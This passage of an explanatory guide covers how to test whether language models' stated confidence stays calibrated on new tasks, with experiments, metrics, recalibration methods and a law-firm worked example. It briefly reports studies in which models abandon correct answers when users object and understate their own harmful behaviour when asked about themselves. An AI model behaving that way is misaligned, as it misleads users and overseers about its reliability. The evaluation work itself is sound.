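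Participants also learned from single results as if ChatGPT were a person. After seeing it solve one problem, they raised their prediction for another, especially if people find the solved problem hard. According to the fitted slopes, success on a problem 80 points harder raised the prediction by about 13 more points. A failure lowered the prediction more if the problem was easy for people, although this effect was about half as large.

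For someone who knows nothing about a model, it is sensible to guess at first that the model will struggle with the questions people find hard, and this guess may be accurate on other tasks or with other models. ChatGPT 3.5 is far weaker than current models, so nobody should expect its pattern of errors to persist. For evaluators, it matters more whether people drop the assumption once they have evidence against it.

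Dreyfuss and Raux tested this by having people assign 60 problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI, and showing them whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants chose who should do ten more problems of each type. The best choice was to give the AI only the high-school problems:

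| Who does the problems | Expected number right, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Human for grade school, AI for high school | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 13.2 |
| Human for everything | 10.1 |

Someone who thinks of the AI as having a single level of mathematical ability will struggle to rely on it for hard problems and on people for easy ones. They will expect an AI that beats people on the hard problems to beat them on the easy ones too. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports a similar belief, that an AI's different abilities are closely related, which people still held after seeing evidence against it.

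How the AI was presented affected how much people relied on it. In one group of 59, it had a name, Morgan, and a human-like logo, and 34% of participants gave it everything. In another group of 58, the instructions called it a "black box" and avoided any human reference, and 15% did. The best choice was made by 55% of participants with Morgan and 73% with the black box. In an earlier sample of 309 people, Dreyfuss and Raux had also found that fewer people gave the black box everything, but they didn't find that more people made the best choice. They think this was because the earlier instructions didn't make clear which problems were hard for people. So describing the AI as a black box fairly reliably reduces overuse, but only the smaller sample provides evidence that it leads people to the best choice.

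A field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions, found the opposite error. Parents and expectant parents saw real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. Other parents had rated the wrong answers equally useless, but some misunderstandings were more reasonable than others. If someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food. Among the 451 people who saw reasonable mistakes, 49% chose to receive a link to the chatbot afterwards, compared with 39% of the 454 who saw unreasonable ones.

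Dreyfuss and Raux consider this an overreaction, because Dewey is mostly accurate and the strange mistakes don't show otherwise. The ratings don't quite establish that people overreact, because two answers can be equally useless to a parent while one is better evidence of a badly built system. People who know nothing else about a chatbot have some reason to worry more about the baby food answer.

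Neither Dreyfuss and Raux nor Vafa and colleagues varied how sure the model sounded, so their results are about trust in a model's ability rather than in its confidence. But the solicitor has to make a similar assumption to extend her trust from contracts to tax. If tax questions look easier to her, she may well expect a sure-sounding answer to be even more reliable there. The model's confidence could be unreliable on exactly those questions without her having any warning.

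### Developers' aims and developers' tests

Developers say they want their models to be honest about uncertainty. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes "Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior", and Anthropic's summary of the document mentions "the high standards of honesty we want Claude to hold". *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists "Calibrated" as one of the qualities under honesty.

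OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The February 2025 version included the guideline "Express uncertainty", according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which may differ from how the models do behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI reported early results on how well its models followed the document, and acknowledged "areas where we can still improve". A model that began every answer with "I'm fairly sure" would follow the guideline, but its stated confidence would be as uninformative as the constant model's.

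Good results on a developer's tests are stronger evidence than a stated aim, but calibration is an average over a particular set of questions. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every question in a benchmark. Half the questions are routine and half are unusual. It gets 98% of the routine ones and 82% of the unusual ones right, which is 90% overall, so it is perfectly calibrated on the benchmark. But a user who answers routine questions herself and asks the model only the unusual ones will find it overconfident by 8 points.

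Users nearly always select which questions they ask a model. Vafa and colleagues make the same point about accuracy, noting that a benchmark fixes the mix of questions in advance, while people choose theirs partly based on what they think the model can do.

The developer may also have tested a different signal from the one the user sees. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal confidence had an AUC of about 0.75 or higher, while people reading the same models' default explanations achieved about 0.6.

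### Using confidence to decide what to check

Confidence can be useful even when it isn't calibrated. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were both overconfident on the multiple-choice questions, even when measured by their internal confidence, but their correct answers still tended to have higher confidence than their wrong ones. An evaluator who has time to check only some of a model's answers could start with the least confident ones.

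A rough calculation shows how much this would help. PaLM 2 was right half the time, so take 100 answers of which 50 are wrong, and suppose she can check 50. If confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, the number of errors she finds depends on the AUC:

| How she chooses 50 answers to check | Errors found | Errors left among the other 50 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 25 | 25 |
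| By people's estimates from default explanations (AUC 0.60) | 29 | 21 |
| By the model's internal confidence (AUC 0.75) | 34 | 16 |

Most users can't see a model's internal confidence, but the percentages stated by the fine-tuned models described earlier had similar AUCs, at least on the kinds of question used in training.

This works only if the ranking holds on the new task, and even then the evaluator can't use the ranking to decide when to stop checking. In the last row of the table, about a third of the answers she left unchecked are wrong. If the model is overconfident, its stated confidence in those answers will imply far fewer errors.

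## How to test whether stated confidence transfers

Only graded answers from the target task can show whether a model's confidence is reliable there. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from graded source answers and ungraded target answers alone. Suppose a model states the same confidence on two new tasks whose questions look alike, but is right 25% of the time on one and 75% on the other. Until someone grades the answers, an evaluator can't tell which task she has, and any number she uses in place of the stated confidence will be off by at least 25 points on one task or both.

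Similar accuracy on the source and the target isn't enough either. Suppose that on both tasks a model states 25% confidence on half its answers and 75% on the rest, and that both levels match its accuracy on the source. On the target, the answers with 25% confidence are right 75% of the time, and those with 75% confidence are right 25% of the time. The model's accuracy is 50% on both tasks, but both confidence levels are off by 50 points on the target.

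Afrin and Shihab tested how well accuracy predicts such failures. They had 13 models rate two small models' answers to questions from eight benchmarks, then fitted a correction to the ratings on one benchmark and applied it to another. The difference in accuracy between the benchmarks correlated only weakly with how badly the corrected ratings did, at 0.25 for one small model's answers (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55) and 0.09 for the other's.

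### Name the decision

The evaluator should first write down how she will use the confidence. Suppose a law firm wants to send a model's answers to clients without review when its confidence is high enough. A right answer saves $10 of a solicitor's time, and a wrong one that gets through costs $90. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, sending it gains $10p - 90(1-p)$ dollars on average, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.90. The firm needs to know how often answers with at least 90% stated confidence are right on the target task. The average gap between confidence and accuracy over all answers doesn't measure this. If the firm only wanted to decide which answers to review first, it would need the confidence to rank answers well by how likely they are to be right, but the stated percentages wouldn't have to be accurate.

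The decision also determines how many answers she has to grade. Suppose 100 of 400 target answers have a stated confidence of 90% or more, and 95 of those are right. The 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about 89% to 98%, so 400 graded answers are slightly too few to show that the firm's requirement is met.

A threshold from the source task can also be far too strict. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that a Llama model answered 28.8% of the questions in ARC Challenge when the threshold was set on MMLU-Pro, another multiple-choice set, compared with 69.5% when it was set on ARC itself. A threshold moved from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, both sets of open factual questions, let no answers through.

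### Choose the target tasks

Since two sets of factual questions can differ that much, the evaluator can't judge distance by appearance. She should test several targets, starting close to the source and changing one thing at a time. If the source is a set of multiple-choice questions on contract law, the targets could be:

| Target task | What changes |
|---|---|
| New contract questions of the same kind | Only the questions |
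| Harder contract questions | Difficulty |
| Tax questions of equal difficulty | Subject |
| Contract questions without answer options | Answer format |
| Pairs of contract questions, where the model picks the one it is more likely to get right | Kind of judgment |
| Clients' own tax questions | Several things at once |

Equal difficulty here means equal accuracy for the model under test. She should select the tax questions using one set of the model's answers and run the test on a fresh set of answers, because the model may have got some questions right by luck the first time.

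Published tests often change several things at once. When Steyvers and colleagues moved from their training sources to TruthfulQA, the subject, the number of answer options and the model's accuracy all changed, so any of these could have caused the worse calibration there.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) includes a cleaner comparison, which stays with mathematics problems but changes their language. It also tests transfer between mathematics benchmarks. One method with a low expected calibration error (ECE) on its source benchmark did worse on the new one than the model's unadjusted token probabilities.

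The evaluator should also decide beforehand which target tasks count as far from the training task. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model's confidence on mathematics and tests it on three other benchmarks. It reports lower ECE than the best comparison method on GPQA (difficult science questions) and TriviaQA, and treats SimpleQA as a more extreme shift to interpret separately. This kind of distinction is more convincing if researchers make it before they see the results.

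### Fix the prompts, measures and pass marks

Before running anything on the target, the evaluator should fix the exact prompts, the confidence scale and whether the model may reason before answering. Allowing reasoning can change both accuracy and ECE far more than feedback does, as it did in the scored-game experiment. The evaluator should also decide how to handle answers without a readable confidence. Afrin and Shihab counted these as 50% and kept them in the data. Dropping them could make a model look better than it is if most of them are answers to hard questions.

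She should set the pass marks at the same time. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), for example, fixed 0.05 in advance as the smallest difference in AUC worth interpreting. The law firm might require all of the following on each target:

- The 95% interval for the gap lies within 5 points of zero.
- The 95% interval for AUC lies above 0.65.
- At least 90% of the answers it would send are right, even at the lower end of the interval.

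With 400 answers, the interval for the gap can extend about 5 points either side, so a model with no measured gap would barely pass. With 1,600 answers, the interval extends about 2.5 points either side. For an AUC of 0.70 with about half the answers right, 400 answers give an interval of about ±0.05.

If the firm wants to find a threshold instead of fixing it at 90%, it shouldn't choose and check the threshold on the same answers. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes a way to avoid this. The firm would divide the graded answers into ten parts, find the lowest threshold that meets the accuracy target on nine of them, and check that threshold on the tenth. It would repeat this until each part had been used for checking, then average the share of answers accepted.

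### Measure before and after, with no target feedback

The evaluator then tests the model on every target with the same questions before and after the source training or feedback. She has to grade the answers both times, because training can change them. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had a similar problem when they trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The training changed that behaviour, so the models' new self-descriptions partly matched their old behaviour.

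A researcher should train a comparison copy of the model on the same questions and answers, but without the confidence targets. Otherwise, she may mistake the effect of practice on the questions for an effect of the confidence training. She should also repeat the training a few times, because results can differ between runs and a confidence interval calculated across questions doesn't include that variation.

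The model must get no feedback on the target task between the two measurements. The evaluator must not include graded target answers in the prompt or tell the model that the target questions are hard. The evaluator also must not use target results to choose between prompts or saved versions of the trained model, because that also fits the model to the target.

### A worked example

Suppose the results are as follows, with 400 target answers and no change in accuracy from training.

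| | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, before training | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Source, after training | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Target, before training | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Target, after training | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Target, original confidence minus 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.18 |

The gap on the target shrank from 0.40 to 0.16, but a blanket reduction in confidence accounts for 0.22 of that 0.24 improvement, so most of it isn't evidence of transfer. Training lowered confidence on the source by 0.22, and subtracting 0.22 from every original confidence on the target would have reduced the gap to 0.18. The trained model is only 2 points less confident on the target than on the source, although it is 18 points less accurate.

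The 95% interval on target accuracy is

$$0.52 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{400}} \approx 0.52 \pm 0.05$$

The remaining gap of 0.16 is therefore too large to be chance. This interval doesn't apply to the difference between 0.16 and 0.18, because both gaps subtract the same accuracy and any error in it cancels. The uncertainty in that difference depends on how far the trained model's confidence in each answer is from the original model's confidence lowered by 0.22. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, their average has an interval of about ±0.02, so the extra 0.02 could just barely be chance.

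The gap doesn't show whether the model got better at ranking its answers. Suppose its AUC on the target rose from 0.60 to 0.72. A blanket reduction in confidence would have left AUC at 0.60, so the training would have improved the model's ranking even though its average confidence hardly adapted to the new task. The evaluator should therefore report accuracy, mean confidence, gap, ECE and AUC separately for each target, with intervals.

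### Compare the model with simpler alternatives

A constant set at the source accuracy is the easiest alternative to beat. It assigns 0.70 to every target answer, so its gap is 0.18 and its AUC is 0.5. Its Brier score is $0.52 \times 0.48 + 0.18^2$, or 0.28. If the trained model can't beat this constant, its confidence is no more useful on the target than a single number taken from the source. The blanket reduction has the same gap but keeps the untrained model's ranking, so it is harder to beat if that ranking was informative.

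One test is to have a second model predict, from the same questions, whether the first will be right. If it predicts as well as the first model does, the first model's confidence may reflect only how hard the questions are in general, which is how Xiao and colleagues interpreted their results. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary test sets can hide self-knowledge, because the models they studied succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. They trained probes on several models' activations to predict one model's success, and tested them on questions that only one of two models got right. On factual questions, probes on a model's own activations predicted its success about 5% better than probes on another model's, but on mathematics problems they had no advantage.

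The disagreement test probably favours the model's own activations. The second model's activations may contain information about its own success. Because the two models usually agree, a probe trained on those activations learns to treat signs that the second model is right as signs that the first is right too. On questions where they disagree, the second model is right only when the first is wrong, so these signs mislead the probe. If the first model's activations predict its success better on these questions, at least one of the two models has private information, but the test doesn't show which one. The evaluator should therefore report the comparison on all questions as well as on the disagreements.

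**Recalibration on the target.** A small graded sample from the target shows what she could have achieved without any source training. Platt scaling, a common method, changes a stated confidence $c$ to

$$\sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(c) + b\bigr), \qquad \text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

where $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. The number $a$ spreads the confidences out or squeezes them together, and $b$ moves them all up or down. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, nothing changes. Temperature scaling fixes $b$ at 0 and adjusts only the spread. It needs less data, but it can't move a confidence from one side of 50% to the other, so it can't fully correct a model that says 90% and is right 30% of the time.

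Both methods can work with few graded answers. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), which covers a single model, temperature scaling gave an average ECE of 0.089 with 10 graded items per question type and 0.078 with 320. Platt scaling did better from 40 items upward, with an ECE of 0.046 at 320. Afrin and Shihab report a "harm rate" (presumably the share of transfers in which recalibration made the ratings worse) of 0.09 for temperature scaling fitted on 16 target answers and 0.34 for Platt scaling fitted on the source. Each of their tests had only 24 answers, so these rates are informative only as averages over many transfers.

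In the worked example, grading 16 answers would give an estimate of the untrained model's gap with a standard error of about 0.12. Subtracting that estimate from every stated confidence would leave an average error of about 0.10, smaller than the 0.16 that remained after source training.

The sample has to contain both right and wrong answers, but a model that is right 95% of the time makes no mistakes in 28% of samples of 25 answers. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) describes a similar problem in recalibrating emotion classifiers. About 50 labels were enough on one new dataset. A second needed more, largely because small samples often included no example of the emotion, and on a third, more labels barely helped.

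Recalibration can't add information that the stated confidence lacks. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that states 90% confidence on every answer and is right 80% of the time. All its mistakes come from confusing minutes with hours. Changing 90% to 80% lowers the Brier score only from 0.17 to 0.16, although anyone who looks at the questions could predict the mistakes.

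Dey and colleagues also propose a betting test for deciding whether to adopt a recalibration, using target answers not used to fit it. The evaluator starts with an imaginary $1 and stakes part of it on each question, betting that the recalibrated confidence will have the smaller squared error. The evaluator adopts the recalibration only if the money grows to $20 or more, which has at most a 5% chance of happening if recalibration doesn't help on average. Across 47,400 replays with different allocations of the data, this kind of test adopted a version that was better 43% of the time, compared with 15% for a more conventional test.

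### The two-quiz design for models

The two-quiz experiment had too few participants to show whether feedback teaches people less about themselves than about others. An evaluator can repeat it with thousands of questions and two models, A and B, that are about equally accurate.

1. Each model estimates, from the question alone, the chance that A will answer correctly and the chance that B will.
2. In the feedback condition, it first sees or trains on graded source answers from the model it is judging. In the other condition, it gets the same questions and answers without the grades.
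3. Both models then make their estimates on the target, with no feedback there.

Let $E$ be the Brier score of the estimates on the target, where lower is better. The "self" score averages A judging A with B judging B, and the "other" score averages A judging B with B judging A. This way, neither condition benefits from having the better judge or the more predictable model. The difference in differences is

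$$D = \bigl(E_{\text{other, no feedback}} - E_{\text{other, feedback}}\bigr) - \bigl(E_{\text{self, no feedback}} - E_{\text{self, feedback}}\bigr)$$

If feedback lowers the score for others from 0.32 to 0.22 and the score for self from 0.36 to 0.30, $D$ is 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04. The Brier score is safer than the gap here, because a gap that went from +0.10 to −0.10 would count as an improvement of 0.20 even though the estimates were as far off as before.

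| Result on the target | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Both improve, $D$ near zero | The models learned something general, such as to state lower numbers or to recognise hard questions |
| Both improve, $D$ positive | Feedback corrected estimates of the other model more, as Grossman and Owens concluded for people |
| Both improve, $D$ negative | Feedback may have helped the models use information about themselves |
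| Neither improves | Nothing transferred, provided that both improved on the source |

If $D$ is negative, the evaluator should check that the self-estimates also have a better AUC on questions where A and B differ. To get an interval for $D$, she can resample the questions, keeping all the estimates for each question together.

A positive $D$ could come from the wording of the request. Blandfort and Pawar asked 12 model configurations to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". When the models could see the test items, their predictions about themselves correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.24, and their predictions about agents in general correlated with it at 0.28. Asking about the model itself lowered its estimates of harmful behaviour by 9 points,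 or by 15 when it had only a description of the situation. If questions about one's own accuracy have a similar effect, self-estimates will start out too favourable. Adding a third subject, "a typical language model", would help separate the effect of the wording from what the models learned.

The evidence is mixed on whether models have information about themselves that other models lack, so the result is hard to predict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped predict its behaviour more than an explanation by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

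### Measurement errors that look like transfer

**Bins and sample size.** Even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE above zero on a finite sample because of chance. If its confidence is near 70% and 400 answers fall evenly into ten bins, its expected ECE is about 0.06. With 100 answers, it is about 0.12. This model would usually fail a test that requires an ECE below 0.05, and an ECE from 1,000 source answers isn't comparable with one from 100 target answers. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that a closely related measure, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, is also biased unless there are few bins relative to the number of answers. The evaluator can estimate the expected ECE by keeping the stated confidences, randomly marking each answer right with its stated probability, calculating ECE, and averaging the results over many repetitions.

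Binning can be a problem because models state so few distinct confidence values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU changed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins, since most of its confidences were values such as 95 and 100. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends bins with equal numbers of answers, but a boundary can still fall among answers that have the same confidence. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a method that adds bins only as long as accuracy keeps rising with confidence. The evaluator should choose a binning method in advance and report the Brier score too.

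**Changes in accuracy.** Calibration can get worse on a harder task even if the model is just as good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers on label shift study this effect, as *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) notes. Suppose right answers get the same spread of confidences on both tasks, and so do wrong answers, but accuracy falls from 70% to 52%. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is right fall by the same factor at every level of confidence:

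$$\frac{0.52/0.48}{0.70/0.30} \approx 0.46$$

An answer given with 80% confidence has 4 to 1 odds of being correct on the source task, but only about 1.86 to 1, or 65%, on the target task. AUC is the same on both tasks, so recalibration would fix this error.

Very low accuracy can make ECE and the Brier score disagree. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that a Llama 3 model had its worst ECE of any language in Chinese (0.42), but almost its best Brier score outside English (0.20). A model that states about 42% confidence and is nearly always wrong would get scores like these. The paper advises against interpreting calibration where accuracy is no better than chance.

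**Contaminated test items.** A model may have seen the target questions and their answers during its original training. Suppose it has memorised 100 of 400 questions, states 99% confidence on them and gets 99 right. On the 300 new questions, it always states 70% confidence and is right 55% of the time. Its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 15 points on the new questions, but by only 11 over the whole set. Its AUC over the whole set is 0.68, although its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones on the new questions. Evaluators should write some questions themselves or use ones published after the model's training data ends, and report those results separately. They should also check that no target question appears in the source training set.

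**Pooled averages.** Pooling can hide a bad result on one target, as it did with TruthfulQA, and it can also create discrimination that no target has. Suppose a model states 90% on every question in an easy set and 30% on every question in a hard set of the same size, and both numbers are correct. Its AUC is 0.5 on each set and 0.81 on the two together. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives a formula for this, in which $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same group:

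$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{between}}$$

Pooling results across tasks can greatly inflate a predictor's AUC. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tested a predictor that knew only how hard each task was. Its AUC for predicting which runs of an AI agent would fail was 0.945 when pooled across tasks, but exactly 0.5, the level of chance, within a task. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) includes pooled results only for completeness, for the same reason.

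**Repeated answers.** Several answers to one question tend to share mistakes, so Dey and colleagues treat each question as a single unit when they calculate uncertainty. If 400 answers come from 100 questions and the results for the same question have a correlation of 0.5, they give about as much information as 160 independent answers. The interval on accuracy is then about ±0.08, instead of the ±0.05 expected from 400 independent answers.

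### Decide how far to rely on the confidence

The evaluator should make this decision separately for each target:

| Result on the target | Use of stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Calibration and AUC both pass | As probabilities |
| AUC passes, calibration fails | Only for ranking |
| AUC is close to 0.5 | Neither |

If the test shows that the model's stated confidence can be read as a probability, the law firm can send answers in which the model states at least 90% confidence, as long as those answers also met the firm's accuracy requirement. This applies to questions like the ones the firm tested. If clients mostly ask unusual questions, the firm needs to test those. It should also repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes.

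If stated confidence ranks answers well on the target task but isn't calibrated, reviewers can start with the least confident answers. They still need graded answers from that task to decide when to stop. Recalibration may make the confidence scores usable as probabilities on that task, if they pass the calibration test on answers that weren't used for fitting. The evaluator should also check that recalibration improves the decision, since Dey and colleagues found that a lower squared error didn't always lead to better choices about what to review.

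If AUC is close to 0.5, the firm shouldn't use stated confidence to decide which answers to send or check, even if the gap is zero. The firm can use a correct average to estimate how many answers are wrong, but not to identify which answers are wrong.

The model in the worked example would pass the ranking test if its AUC of 0.72 held up, but it fails the probability test because its stated confidence is 16 points too high. If it passed both tests on harder contract questions and failed both on tax questions, the firm could use its confidence for contract questions of either difficulty but would have to review every tax answer.
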